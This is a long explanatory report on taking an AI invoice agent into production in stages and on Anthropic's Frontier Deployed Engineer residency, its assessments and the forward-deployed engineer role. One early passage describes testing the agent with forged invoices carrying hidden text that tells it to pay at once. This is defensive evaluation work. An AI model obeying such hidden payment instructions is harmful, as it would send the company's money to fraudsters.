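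The risk department will also want to know what the agent does when somebody tries to cheat it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which is about AI models in general, warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and the same applies to this agent. The engineer might write 60 forged invoices, some with hidden text telling the agent to pay at once, and find that the agent refers all of them. A fraudster could still find a method the test didn't cover, so the limit in ordinary code has to stay.

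### Phase 3: prove it in production

Before the agent does any real work, Anthropic's engineers set up the production system and run the agent there in shadow mode, alongside the team that does the work today. The invoice agent receives each live invoice and records what it would do, but has no permission to prepare payments. The clerks work as usual, preferably without seeing the agent's answers, which might influence their own.

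Shadow mode needs live data, so the security team has to approve the agent's access before that phase starts. Following the phases in order makes it hard to leave the first security review until the week before launch.

Live work nearly always includes cases that the evaluation left out. On the third day, the invoice agent receives a batch of credit notes, which suppliers send when they owe the company money, and tries to pay them. The 400 test cases had none, because the engineer had collected only documents labelled as invoices. The engineer fixes the fault, adds 15 credit notes to the evaluation and starts the count again.

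Over the next month the agent receives 10,000 invoices and would have prepared 7,200 payments. Its decision differs from the clerk's on 60 of these. A senior clerk reviews all 60 without knowing which answer came from the agent, and finds that the agent was wrong 22 times and the clerk 31 times. In the other seven cases, either answer was acceptable. The agent's error rate is 0.31%, compared with 0.43% for the clerks on the same invoices.

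This comparison misses any invoice on which the agent and the clerk made the same mistake. Such mistakes add equally to both error counts, so the agent's error rate is still slightly lower, but both true rates may be higher than measured. Reviewing a random sample of the invoices on which they agreed would help to show how much higher.

Shadow mode also can't show how people will behave once they depend on the agent. The clerks checked everything during the trial because it was their job. In six months they may approve the agent's suggestions without looking, and the few who know how to deal with the warehouse may have left.

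### Phase 4: go live

The go/no-go decision is a formal choice to launch the agent or hold it back, based on the acceptance criteria from phase 2 and the results from phase 3.

| Criterion (illustrative) | Agreed in phase 2 | Result in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments, as a share of payments prepared | at most 0.5% | 0.31% (22 of 7,200) |
| Invoices dealt with alone | at least 70% | 72% |
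| Payments to unknown bank accounts | none | none |
| Referral notes with the right reason | at least 95% | 97% (194 of 200 checked) |

The agent meets every criterion, but the first only narrowly. It made 22 errors, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to just under 0.5%. At the observed rate, its wrong payments would cost about $3,300 a month, compared with $4,650 for the clerks' mistakes on the same invoices.

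The engineer should not make this decision alone. Anthropic describes risk and compliance staff as the people who own the outcome if something goes wrong, and by signing off they accept the remaining risk on the company's behalf. They would probably ask for more than the table. The agent has to keep a record of each payment, because an auditor may want to know two years later why the company paid a particular bill. Somebody also has to be able to switch the agent off, and there must be enough clerks to take over if that happens on the last day of the month.

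The decision is harder when the agent narrowly fails. Suppose it had made 60 wrong payments in the shadow month, a rate of 0.83%. These would have cost $9,000, far less than the clerks' time it saved, so the finance director could reasonably argue for launching anyway, and might be right. But that would also mean relaxing the limit after seeing the results, and the pressure to do so comes just when everyone is tired of the project. Because the limit is in writing, the risk department has to agree openly to change it. Otherwise the agent goes back to phase 3.

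A launch can be gradual. The company might let the agent handle invoices under $1,000 for the first two weeks, with a clerk checking every tenth payment, and then raise the limit.

### Phase 5: sustain

After launch, someone has to keep the agent working as the business, its suppliers and the models change. This work has no natural end, so it needs an owner and a budget, which a project planned to end at launch probably won't have.

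The owner's first difficulty is that there are no longer correct answers to check the agent's work against. In shadow mode a clerk also processed every invoice, but now nobody does. Anthropic recommends combining several imperfect methods: automated evaluations at every change, monitoring of the live system, user complaints, and a weekly reading of some transcripts. Each catches some problems the others miss.

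A weekly sample is not enough, because it would take months to be sure that the error rate had doubled. If a clerk checks 200 of the agent's payments each week and 0.31% are wrong, the clerk will find about six mistakes every ten weeks on average, or about twelve if the rate doubles. Other signs are quicker. When a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, the agent may suddenly refer nine in ten of them to the clerks instead of two in ten, which the owner can see within days.

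The owner then needs to find out what the agent did with those invoices. In October, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces, or step-by-step records, in a format that many companies already use to monitor other software. Traces make a fault much easier to locate when someone reviews them.

New models are the other regular source of work. Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), a session for software companies, began from the claim that most teams with agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product. Anthropic's description of the session gave no figures for this, and Anthropic wants customers to adopt its new models quickly. But the invoice company certainly couldn't tell without its evaluation. Anthropic says that teams without an evaluation face weeks of testing when a model comes out, while teams with one can upgrade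 in days.

The owner has to look at the kinds of errors in an evaluation as well as the total score. Suppose a new model gets 96 of the 100 held-back invoices right and the old one gets 94. If the new model's four errors include two wrong payments costing $150 each, while the old model's six are all unnecessary referrals costing $3 each, the new model is worse for this company.

Anthropic argues that a repeatable process is as valuable as the agent itself. If the company next wants an agent for employees' expense claims, the security team will already know what to ask, and the risk department will have criteria to adapt. If that halves the 600 hours of implementation, the second agent will cost $67,500 instead of $112,500. The engineer will still have to sit with the people who check the claims, because knowing how the invoice clerks work won't help much with expenses.

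## Nomination, the four-day course and the twelve-week residency

Engineers need a nomination from their employer to enter the FDE Residency, and Anthropic decides which nominees to accept. Suppose the company in the invoice agent example hasn't started building the agent yet and wants to send one of its engineers, Marta, to learn how. Marta has worked on payment systems for eleven years. Last year she used a language model to build a search tool for the company's contracts, but she has never built an agent.

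### Nomination and selection

Millward reported that interested organisations should first ask their Anthropic account team, the staff who look after a customer or partner, whether they are eligible to nominate anyone. Anthropic has not published its criteria for organisations. Millward wrote of organisations "receiving a nomination", which suggests that Anthropic offers an organisation places and the organisation then picks people to fill them.

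Both customers and partners can take part. Shambhavi told Millward that the programme is for consultancies of various sizes, including boutiques, and that Anthropic wants partners with expertise in a range of industries. But a small company that buys Claude online may have no account team to ask. Freelancers and engineers between jobs have no employer to nominate them, and engineers between jobs also have nowhere to carry out the project.

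Anthropic then interviews the nominees, according to IT之家. Millward lists four things it looks for: an understanding of engineering fundamentals, communication skills, experience building with language models, and experience helping other people adopt AI. Anthropic also has criteria it hasn't named, and it hasn't said how much each criterion counts. Marta's years on payment systems should satisfy the first, and her search tool the third. Having taught the legal department to use the tool would help with the fourth. A colleague who has written far more AI code but never persuaded anyone else to use it might be a weaker candidate.

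The interview is a useful check on employers. Kanchwala reported that companies nominate their strongest hands-on engineers, but these are also the people a company can least spare for three months, so a manager might prefer to nominate someone who is free. An interviewer could at least find out whether the nominee has written code in recent years.

### A named project, but no experience with agents

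Each nominee needs a specific Claude project to lead after the course. Shambhavi said that while Anthropic was building the programme, people consistently told it that applying Claude to actual work "is what makes this real". The project also takes up nearly all of the programme, so without one a nominee would have four days of training and then nothing to practise on for twelve weeks.

Naming the project early also tests the employer's commitment. An employer that proposes "an agent that matches 10,000 irregular invoices a month to orders" has counted the invoices, and its finance department probably wants the agent, whereas one that proposes "something with AI in finance" may not have thought about it much.

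Anthropic doesn't require experience of building agents, most likely because few senior engineers have taken one into production. Requiring it would exclude many of the people the programme is for. Agents are also quicker to learn than the rest of the job. A good engineer can learn in a day how an agent calls a tool, but may need years to learn what goes wrong in a payment system at month-end. Anthropic does ask for experience with language models, which is a sensible minimum. Marta already knows from her search tool that a model's wrong answers can sound confident.

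The order is a little awkward, though, because Marta has to name her project before she attends the course, which Kanchwala reported covers how to choose a use case. She might learn on the first day that ordinary code would do the job better. The account team or the interviewer could catch some of these mistakes beforehand if they ask about the project in enough detail.

### The contrast with Claude Corps

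Claude Corps, the fellowship whose job advertisement describes how to hand over a finished tool, is instead for people early in their careers. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with an initial $150 million, to place 1,000 fellows for a year each with at least 400 American nonprofits. The first hosts included a food bank in Texas and a group that surveys coral reefs in Florida. Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows*, a later FAQ for applicants, gives most of the details below.

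| | FDE Residency | Claude Corps |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Nomination by an employer | Open application |
| Experience | Senior software engineers who have built with language models | Everyday use of AI; no coding or degree needed |
| Project | Named before the course | Set by the host organisation |
| Initial training | Four days in person, including a graded practical | Two weeks online, then a week in person |
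| Length | Twelve weeks after the course | Twelve months, including the training |
| Support | Anthropic engineers, for an unpublished number of hours | About five hours of training a week, a mentor and office hours |
| Employer | The engineer's existing one | CodePath, a nonprofit that pays each fellow $85,000 a year |

Claude Corps selects people before matching them with work. Applicants fill in a short form, take two online courses, do a take-home assessment, and speak to staff in a 25-minute call and two 20-minute interviews. Those who succeed meet two or three possible hosts, and both sides rank their preferences. Communication matters in both programmes, but Claude Corps looks for quick learners, while the residency looks for engineers who have already built things.

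Claude Corps at first accepted only people with less than two years of full-time work experience. Anthropic has since dropped that limit, though it still describes the programme as a first step in a career. Marta could therefore apply, but she would have to leave her job, and she would learn less about leading a difficult engineering project than she would in the residency.

Anthropic's initial commitment to Claude Corps comes to $150,000 per fellow, compared with $10,000 per engineer in the residency. Much of the gap is salary, which a resident's employer already pays.

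### The four-day course

For the first three days, Marta works in person with Anthropic engineers and licensed instructors on simulated deployments in a business. Kanchwala reported that the simulation runs from choosing a use case to the security review. Anthropic hasn't published a day-by-day timetable or said who licenses the instructors. Presumably Anthropic licenses them itself, because its engineers couldn't teach 10,000 people and also do their normal jobs.

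Such an exercise might use an imaginary insurer that wants to settle claims faster. On the first day, Marta could question an instructor playing the head of claims and choose between three proposals for an agent. She could build the agent on the second day and test it on sample claims. On the third day, an instructor playing the security officer might point out that the agent can read medical records it doesn't need.

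Simulation helps with teaching because a wrong payment loses no money and instructors can shorten a two-month wait for data access to two minutes. They can also plant a fault and see who finds it, which is rarely possible in a real company because nobody knows where all the faults are.

But an instructor playing a claims clerk isn't afraid of losing a job, so Marta will get less practice at winning people over. She also has only 24 hours for the simulations, at eight hours a day for three days, while the invoice project should take about 750. She can probably try each step only once or twice.

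The graded practical on the fourth day uses a new scenario, so Marta can't pass by repeating what she did for the insurer. If she passes, she becomes a resident and goes back to her employer.

### Twelve weeks on a real project

Marta now leads the invoice project, working with the company's own data and security team. IT之家 described the role as one that needs permission to create new ways of working inside a company, which Anthropic can't give her. If the finance director won't let her change how the clerks handle disputed bills, she can build the agent but can't do much else.

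Time is likely to be the main difficulty. Marta would have 480 hours in twelve full-time weeks, so her colleagues would have to supply the other 270, or the company would have to start before the course. If her manager expects her to keep doing half of her old job, she would have only 240 hours. Anthropic hasn't said how much of a resident's week the employer must set aside.

A plan that fits the whole project into twelve weeks might look like this:

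| Weeks | Marta's work on the invoice agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sit with the clerks, agree the acceptance criteria and show the design to the security team |
| 3–5 | Build the agent and its evaluation |
| 6–7 | Connect the agent to the live accounting system and complete the security review |
| 8–11 | Run the agent in shadow mode |
| 12 | Make the go/no-go decision with the finance and risk departments |

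This leaves no room for delays. If the owner of the accounting system has a two-month queue and Marta asks for access on her first day back, she will get it in week 9. A month in shadow mode would then run past the end of the residency, so the company should request access when it nominates her. Even if everything goes well, almost all the work of looking after the live agent will come after the twelve weeks. Anthropic hasn't said whether a project must be live by the end, though its stated goal is to teach engineers to get systems into production.

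#### Support from Anthropic

Millward called the support "cohort-based", which suggests group sessions, while IT之家 wrote that mentors from Anthropic continue to guide the engineers. The programme may offer both. Anthropic is more specific about its separate research residency, whose participants get regular one-on-one guidance.

Group sessions could work well for problems that many companies share. An engineer from Novo Nordisk might already have answered the objection that Marta's security team has just raised. Group sessions work less well when the problem involves confidential data. Morgan Stanley is unlikely to let its engineer show client records to a group that includes Deloitte consultants, and it may not let Anthropic's engineers see them either. A mentor who can't read the agent's transcripts can give only fairly general advice.

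Residents are supposed to do the project at their own organisation, but consultants normally work for clients, and consultancies make up five of the eight organisations that Anthropic named. In a statement quoted by Millward, Ramalingam said that Accenture's forward-deployed engineers work "inside client workflows". Anthropic hasn't said whether a client's project also qualifies. Building an agent for Accenture itself would avoid the need for a client's consent, but would give the engineer less practice at client work.

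#### If the employer cancels the project

A company may cancel a resident's project, for example after a budget cut or a change of finance director. Anthropic hasn't said whether the resident can then switch to another project, join a later cohort or go to the final assessment with unfinished work.

Sometimes cancelling is also the right decision. Suppose Marta finds in week 2 that a better supplier form would make the agent unnecessary. She should say so, but if she needs a finished agent to earn the badge, she has a strong personal reason to keep going. Anthropic could remove this incentive by letting residents replace a project or by giving credit for a well-supported decision to stop.

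Claude Corps at least tells its fellows to contact their CodePath mentor if a placement goes badly, and CodePath then works with them and the host to find a solution. The equivalent for Marta would be someone at Anthropic who could discuss the project with her manager.

### Cities, cohort sizes and cost

IT之家 reported on October 13 that cohorts had started in New York and San Francisco, but didn't say the same of London, the third city, so London may have begun later. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced more cities or named more participants by early December, though its launch announcement said the first cohorts also included "others" besides the eight organisations it listed. Millward quoted Corfield as wanting the Academy to reach "every geography". For now, Commonwealth Bank of Australia has to fly its engineers from Sydney across the Pacific or send people from an overseas office.

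If the first residents returned to work in mid-October, their twelve weeks will end in early January, which fits Anthropic's forecast of the first badges in early 2027. Many banks restrict changes to their live systems around the end of the year, so some of the first residents may have an agent ready that they can't yet launch.

Anthropic has not published cohort sizes, but its target gives some idea of the scale. For 10,000 engineers to finish by the end of 2027, the last must start by about the beginning of October that year. That leaves roughly 52 weeks of courses, so an average of about 190 engineers would have to start each week, or more than 60 in each of the three cities. The programme is still in early access and presumably below that rate, so later cohorts would have to be larger, more frequent or in more places.

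Anthropic has not published how many hours of support residents get, and the number greatly affects how many staff the program needs. At 190 new engineers a week, it would have about 2,300 residents at a time. Giving each of them one private hour a week would take nearly 60 full-time staff, not counting preparation. One hour a week for each group of 20 would take about three. At full scale, most support will therefore probably have to be in groups, and the first residents may get more individual attention than later ones.

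Anthropic has not published a fee either. Its $100 million commitment suggests that it will bear much of the cost, but employers may still have to pay something, and they certainly give up their engineers' time. At the $150 an hour used for the invoice project, Marta's four days on the course cost her employer $4,800, plus travel. Her twelve weeks cost another $72,000, but the company would have spent most of that on the invoice agent anyway.

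### The comparison with medical residency

Anthropic took the idea of a residency from medicine. Millward reported that its residents, like medical residents, learn from practitioners, practise on realistic cases and receive credentials after passing assessments. Kanchwala wrote that the programme trains engineers "the way hospitals train doctors".

The similarity is real in one important respect, because people learn this kind of work by doing it with help from someone who has done it before. Marta will learn things from the clerks that she couldn't learn from a lecture. The programme also increases her responsibility in stages, from a simulation to a real system.

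The supervision is looser than in a hospital, however, where a senior doctor shares responsibility for the patient and can take over if a resident is making a mistake. An Anthropic engineer who advises Marta's cohort probably can't log in to her company's accounting system. If the agent starts paying the wrong suppliers, her employer has to notice and stop it.

Medical residency, which follows medical school, is also much longer. In the United States it typically lasts three to seven years, depending on the specialty. In that time a doctor treats hundreds of patients with different illnesses, while Marta leads one project. She might never see an agent fail badly or have to tell a director that a project isn't worth finishing.

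The difference in length is less serious than it looks because Marta is already experienced. She is like a surgeon who learns a new type of operation on a short course and then performs the first one with advice from a colleague. Twelve weeks is reasonable for that. It is more doubtful for an engineer with little experience, which is one reason the selection of nominees matters so much.

Medicine also separates the people who train doctors from those who assess them. In the United States, an independent council accredits residency programmes, state medical boards license doctors, and specialty boards run their own examinations. Anthropic designs its own residency, chooses and teaches the residents, and decides who passes. It has not announced any outside accreditation.

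The badge also differs from a medical licence because the law doesn't require anyone to hold it to do the work. Marta's employer could have let her build the invoice agent without any training from Anthropic, and it can leave her in charge of the agent even if she fails the final assessment.

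## The assessments and the badges

The FDE Residency has two tests. The first is a graded practical, a simulated deployment on the last day of the course, which determines who becomes a resident. Residents then take a final assessment after the twelve weeks to earn the badge. Anthropic has not published the form of the final assessment, though Millward reported that it is also practical.

华尔街见闻's *Claude砸1亿美元办培训班，你的第一张AI文凭要来了？*, a Chinese article that follows the programme's official website, gives the best indication of what the tests should cover. According to the article, engineers have to choose a problem worth solving, build the solution on the company's own systems and data, get it through a security review and teach colleagues to use it. A test that examined only the code of Marta's invoice agent would not cover most of this work.

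### The names and dates of the credentials

Press reports disagree about the name of the first credential. Millward wrote that engineers who pass the graded practical receive "Claude FDE Resident status", while Kanchwala called it the Claude Resident Engineer badge. Kanchwala's version is probably the official name, because 华尔街见闻 also uses it, leaving it in English within a Chinese text. Millward's phrase may just describe the holder's place in the programme.

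The first credential's official name, "Claude Resident Engineer", could mislead employers. Marta could put it on her CV after four days of training, before she has deployed anything, and a recruiter might mistake it for the Frontier Deployed Engineer badge. Anthropic hasn't said whether engineers keep the first credential if they fail the final assessment.

Anthropic's *Claude Certified Architect*, a set of answers for exam candidates from the first half of 2026, mentions an "upcoming" Black Belt certification for forward-deployed engineers. It suggests that people who passed the architect exam might be among the first to receive it, but says the details were undecided. The badge may have grown out of that plan, although the published entry criteria for the residency don't include passing an exam.

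Anthropic is very unlikely to issue the first badges before early 2027. Even a resident who began the twelve weeks on Monday, October 5, three days after the announcement, would finish on December 25, and graders would then need time to decide. Residents who started in mid-November won't finish until early February, so any results published in January will cover only the first few cohorts.

### Unpublished rules

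Anthropic publishes detailed rules for its written Claude certifications but doesn't appear to have done so for the badge. The certification rules show what Anthropic still has to decide or announce for the badge.

| | Rule for the written exams | Open question for the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Closed book, with no AI assistants | May candidates use Claude, as they would at work? |
| Pass mark | 720 on a scale from 100 to 1,000 | Can a very good agent make up for a poor security review? |
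| Marking | Multiple-choice and multiple-response questions, with the score on screen at the end | Who are the graders, and do they know the candidate? |
| Retakes | Waits of 14, 30 and then 90 days, with up to four attempts in twelve months | Does a retake need a new project? |
| Expiry | After twelve months, with a free, unsupervised test for renewal | Does the badge expire at all? |
| Appeals | Within 14 days | Who reviews a grader's judgement? |

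The rules may also change after the first cohorts. Anthropic at first allowed only one attempt at the architect exam, and it has since extended how long a certification lasts from six months to twelve.

Renewal will be particularly difficult because new models can make a test obsolete. 华尔街见闻 reports that this happened to one of Anthropic's hiring tests, which asked applicants to speed up a program on a simulated chip and let them use AI. In two hours, with some human hints, Claude Opus 4.5 came close to the best result any applicant had achieved in that time, and that applicant had also relied heavily on Claude. If Anthropic had raised the pass mark, the best strategy might have been to wait for the model to finish. The test's author instead gave applicants more unusual instructions and constraints, and left them to decide which debugging tools they needed.

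The final assessment will need similar maintenance. A task that requires a skilled engineer in January 2027 may require only the latest version of Claude by December. For renewal, Anthropic could ask badge holders to diagnose an agent that has started to fail with a new model. This would cost much more than an unsupervised online test, but it would check the part of the job that changes fastest.

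### A simulated deployment compared with a written exam

Medical schools have long had the same choice between asking people about a job and watching them do it. In *The Assessment of Clinical Skills/Competence/Performance* (1990), the medical educator George Miller distinguished four levels: a doctor knows something, knows how to use it, shows how in a test, and does it in practice. A multiple-choice exam can test the first two levels. The graded practical tests the third, and the twelve weeks at least give an assessor the chance to observe the fourth.

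Anthropic also says its written exams validate "applied skills". Credly's *Claude Certified Developer*, a page about a newer certification for experienced engineers, says that holders can diagnose failures and lead the response to an incident. If this certification uses the same format as the earlier four, candidates demonstrate these skills by choosing from a list of answers. A good question could test whether Marta knows what to do first when the invoice agent starts paying bills twice, but not whether she would persuade the finance director to switch the agent off at month-end.

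#### Validity

A test is valid to the extent that its results support the conclusions people draw from them. An employer who sees the badge will conclude that the holder can take a Claude system into production. The graded practical resembles that work much more closely than an exam does, which is a good reason to expect it to be more valid.

But a test that resembles the job doesn't necessarily predict performance better than a written one. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed decades of hiring research and estimated that job knowledge tests correlate at 0.40 with later job performance, and work samples at 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These averages cover many jobs and tests of varying quality, so they don't show that a written exam would be better for deployment engineers,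 but they suggest that Anthropic should measure the advantage of its practical before relying on it.

#### Reliability

A test is reliable if the same person would get much the same result on another day, with another task or from another grader. Written exams have an advantage here because they can cover dozens of topics, while the graded practical uses one scenario. Marta might do very well on a scenario about disputed card payments but struggle with one about a hospital ward's rota.

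Research on practical tests suggests this is a serious problem. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (1993), Shavelson, Baxter and Gao examined tests in which schoolchildren did hands-on tasks such as science experiments. The choice of task affected a child's score far more than the choice of rater. Many medical schools deal with this by sending students around a circuit of short stations, each with a different patient and examiner. Anthropic could do the same with some of the skills, for example by giving everyone three faulty agents to diagnose. A whole deployment would be harder to break up, because an early mistake in choosing the problem matters most when the engineer has to deal with the consequences later.

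#### Agreement between graders

Graders of a practical also have to agree about what they saw. Suppose two graders separately judge the same 100 candidates. Both pass 60, both fail 20, and each passes ten whom the other fails. They agree 80% of the time, but some of that agreement could be chance. Each passed 70 candidates, and two graders who each passed 70% at random would agree about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

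Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance. It divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement, so here it is (80 − 58) ÷ (100 − 58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a fifth of these candidates, the badge would depend on who graded them.

Specific criteria usually help graders agree. Two graders will agree more often on whether a candidate noticed that an agent could read medical records it didn't need than on a mark out of five for "security awareness". Martin's advice to judge an agent's output against true-or-false claims works for assessing engineers too. But agreement doesn't make a test valid, since the same fluent presentation may sway both graders.

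### Judging one engineer by a team's project

If the final assessment judges the resident's project, the result will partly depend on the employer. Marta has to wait two months for access to the accounting system. Another resident may work at a company that already has an MCP server for its orders and a finance director who has wanted an agent for a year. Marta may be the better engineer, but her agent is still in shadow mode in week 12, while the other resident's goes live in week 10.

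Graders could give more weight to harder projects, as diving scores do for harder dives, but nobody has a table of difficulties for AI projects like the one published for diving. Without one, a resident has a reason to choose an easy project, when the employer needs residents to take on hard ones.

Colleagues' work makes it even harder to judge one person. Even if Marta works on the invoice agent full-time, other people do more than a third of the work. If someone on the security team designed the block on unknown bank accounts, the agent's perfect record there is weak evidence of Marta's ability. Consultancies will have the same difficulty, since Ramalingam told Millward that Accenture's engineers work in "multidisciplinary teams". But the graders can't ignore what colleagues did, because getting good work out of them is part of the role.

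Claude's help may be the hardest to separate from a candidate's own skill. 华尔街见闻 describes an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026. In it, 52 mostly junior developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a quiz right afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code themselves, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished slightly faster, but not by a statistically significant amount. Participants who asked the AI for explanations generally did better. Senior engineers may behave differently.

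A grader could test how well Marta understands her agent by asking, for example, why it refers an invoice when two orders match, and what would break if suppliers started sending one invoice for several orders. The clerks could separately describe what she did when they objected to the agent. If two graders spent three hours each on every candidate, assessing 10,000 candidates would take 60,000 hours, or about a year's work for 33 people.

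A second simulation would make candidates easier to compare, since everyone could face the same obstacles, but Anthropic would learn little from it about the twelve weeks. The best design probably combines a simulation to compare engineers with an interview about the project to check what each did in a real company.

### How many badge holders would meet the standard

Any of these tests will make some mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 residents take the final assessment and 40 of them meet the standard. If 90% of those 40 pass (36 people) and 20% of the other 60 wrongly pass (12 people), then 48 people earn the badge, and 36 of them, or 75%, meet the standard.

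The share changes a great deal with the false-pass rate, the proportion of weaker candidates who pass by mistake:

| False-pass rate (invented) | Badge holders who meet the standard | Badge holders who don't | Overall pass rate | Share of badge holders who meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 3 | 39% | 92% |
| 10% | 36 | 6 | 42% | 86% |
| 20% | 36 | 12 | 48% | 75% |
| 40% | 36 | 24 | 60% | 60% |

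An employer therefore gains most from a lower false-pass rate. Halving it from 20% to 10% raises the share of good engineers among those who pass from 75% to 86%. Passing every good engineer while the false-pass rate stayed at 20% would raise that share only to 77%. This change would matter more to the four good engineers who now fail than to the employer.

Retakes could make the badge much less reliable. If Anthropic allowed four attempts, as it does for the written exams, a weaker candidate with a 20% chance of passing each time would have a 59% chance of passing eventually (1 − 0.8⁴). About 35 of the 60 weaker candidates would then pass, along with nearly all of the 40 good engineers, and only 53% of badge holders would meet the standard. This assumes that everyone uses all four attempts if necessary and that nobody improves between attempts. Candidates would presumably learn something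 from failing, particularly if they had to lead another project before trying again.

Selection and training matter as much as the test. If 80 of the 100 residents met the standard, the original test would pass 72 of them and four of the other 20, so 95% of badge holders would meet the standard. The graded practical should help by screening out some weaker engineers before the twelve weeks begin. But if confident speakers have an advantage on both tests, the same weaker candidates may pass both.

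### Hard exams and pass rates

Corfield told Millward that Anthropic was making its exams "tricky to pass" because it wanted a very high bar. He was describing the company's exams in general. He also said that passing a test is not enough to make someone a Frontier Deployed Engineer, which fits the requirement to lead a project.

A test that most people fail can still be a bad test. If Anthropic passed 48 of the 100 residents by lottery, more than half would fail, yet only about 40% of badge holders would meet the standard, the same share as among all 100 residents. The word "tricky" is slightly worrying for this reason. Careless engineers may miss a question with a misleading detail, but so may engineers who would have asked a colleague about that detail at work.

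Pass rates alone would therefore be a fairly poor measure of the badge's quality. In the invented example, 48% pass in the group with 40 good engineers and 76% pass in the group with 80, but the badge is more trustworthy in the second group even though more people pass. A low rate might come from a high standard, poor nominations or a confusing test. If almost everyone passed both tests, though, the badge would mostly reflect Anthropic's selection and training.

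It would be more useful if Anthropic published separate pass rates for the two tests, for first attempts and retakes, and for engineers who had taken agents into production before the course. If those engineers passed no more often than the rest, the tests might be measuring the wrong things, or the training might be good enough to close the gap. The first results will be hard to interpret in any case. If 24 of the first 30 residents passed (80%), the long-run pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

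## How the role relates to the forward-deployed engineer model

Anthropic chose the name Frontier Deployed Engineer over the usual term, forward-deployed engineer, which the software company Palantir made popular. Palantir sent its engineers into other organisations, while many holders of Anthropic's badge will work for the company they are trying to change. IT之家 treated the two jobs as essentially the same.

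### The original role at Palantir

Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data so that people can analyse it and act on it. Its engineers became known for spending months at a time inside government agencies and large companies, building systems alongside the staff, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon launches $1B Forward Deployed Engineering unit to compete with OpenAI*. Palantir called these engineers "Deltas", and until 2016 it had more of them than ordinary software engineers, as Orosz reported in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (2025).

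Some Palantir engineers worked in unusual places. Anjor Kanekar, who did the job for seven years, told Orosz about working on the final assembly line at Airbus. Others worked on computer systems with no internet connection. Meline von Brentano, a Palantir executive, wrote that the company took the best engineers it could find and "ejected them from the comfort of a Palo Alto office". Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, quotes that line and a Palantir job listing that compares the role to being chief technology officer of a start-up. In one day, an engineer might handle a huge dataset, code a web application for a customer and talk to that customer's executives.

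The engineers also brought what they learned back to Palantir. Orosz defines a forward-deployed engineer as one who alternates between a customer's team and the teams that build the core product. For example, an engineer might find that a factory lists the same part under three numbers and write a program to match them, while colleagues do the same at two other factories. Back at headquarters, they can replace the three programs with one feature that every customer gets, so the next factory takes less work.

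*Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*, an article by the research and advisory firm Forrester, credits Palantir with showing that engineers in the field could feed customers' real constraints into product plans faster than any customer advisory board. This is an important part of the model's economics because a customer pays for a solution to its own problem, and the vendor also learns something it can sell to others.

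### Consultants, solutions architects and sales engineers

Three older jobs overlap with this one. If the company with the invoice problem were buying a finished product from a software vendor, it might meet all of them:

- A sales engineer, whom many vendors call a solutions engineer, shows the product working on sample invoices before the company signs a contract.
- A solutions architect designs how the product will fit with the accounting system, and often leaves most of the building to the company's own engineers.
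- A consultant studies how the finance department works and recommends changes, which may or may not include the product.

A forward-deployed engineer may do some of each job, but also writes the code that goes into production. When OpenAI created the role in early 2025, it also kept the role separate from its solutions architects, whose work Orosz describes as closer to professional services. Orosz finds the difference between forward-deployed engineers and solutions engineers less clear, and says it is mainly in how much each contributes to the core product.

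Companies use the title loosely. Some of the employers Orosz looked at wanted help closing sales, others wanted people to look after customers, and the AI start-up Lindy wanted a "technical consultant" who would build workflows without code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* was later more critical. According to daily.dev's summary, it argues that the modern role is essentially that of a consultant or solutions architect, with a lot of integration and customer hand-holding and little new engineering.

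Consultants partly agree. Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, reports that McKinsey describes the line between the two jobs as blurry in its explainer, and that one of the firm's leaders thinks they are merging. In November 2026, EY (2026) introduced into its audit business "Assurance Forward Deployed Engineers", who combine auditing with AI and engineering skills. Their work is very different from forward-deployed engineering on the Airbus assembly line.

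Palantir has called most copies of its model "a half measure", according to LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026). Palantir has a reason to criticize the copies, since it gains from being seen as the original. Still, the clearest difference between the original role and consulting is that the engineers contribute to the core product, and a company that drops this part is mostly giving consulting a new name.

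### Adoption by AI companies in 2025 and 2026

AI companies took up the role in 2025, for much the same reason Palantir had needed it. A language model is a general product, and somebody has to fit it to a particular company's data and working habits. By November, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere were rapidly expanding their forward-deployed engineering teams, according to Financial Times research cited in eWeek's *Why Forward-Deployed Engineers Are in High Demand* (2025).

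Funding for forward-deployed engineering became much larger in 2026. By Forrester's count, four technology companies committed roughly $9 billion between May 4 and July 15 to placing engineers in their customers' organisations. Google Cloud added $750 million for its partners.

| Company | Commitment in 2026 | Published staff numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and investors (Ode) | $1.5 billion | Roughly 160 engineers in August |
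| OpenAI (OpenAI Deployment Company) | $4 billion at first | About 150 from its first acquisition, the British firm Tomoro |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $1 billion | "Thousands" |
| Microsoft (Frontier Company) | $2.5 billion | 6,000 people |

The amounts aren't strictly comparable. The $1.5 billion behind Ode, Anthropic's services company, comes from Anthropic and a group of investors. The $1 billion from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, covers more than engineers' pay. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) lists marketing funds, credits and allocations for partners among the uses of the money.

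AWS has given the most detail about how its engineers will work. Quartz (2026) reported that each client gets about five or six of them for roughly 45 days. AWS charges a fixed price based on outcomes rather than by the hour. Amazon says many of these engineers build its AI services, which keeps the role's traditional link to the product. It also says customers should be self-sufficient when the engineers leave.

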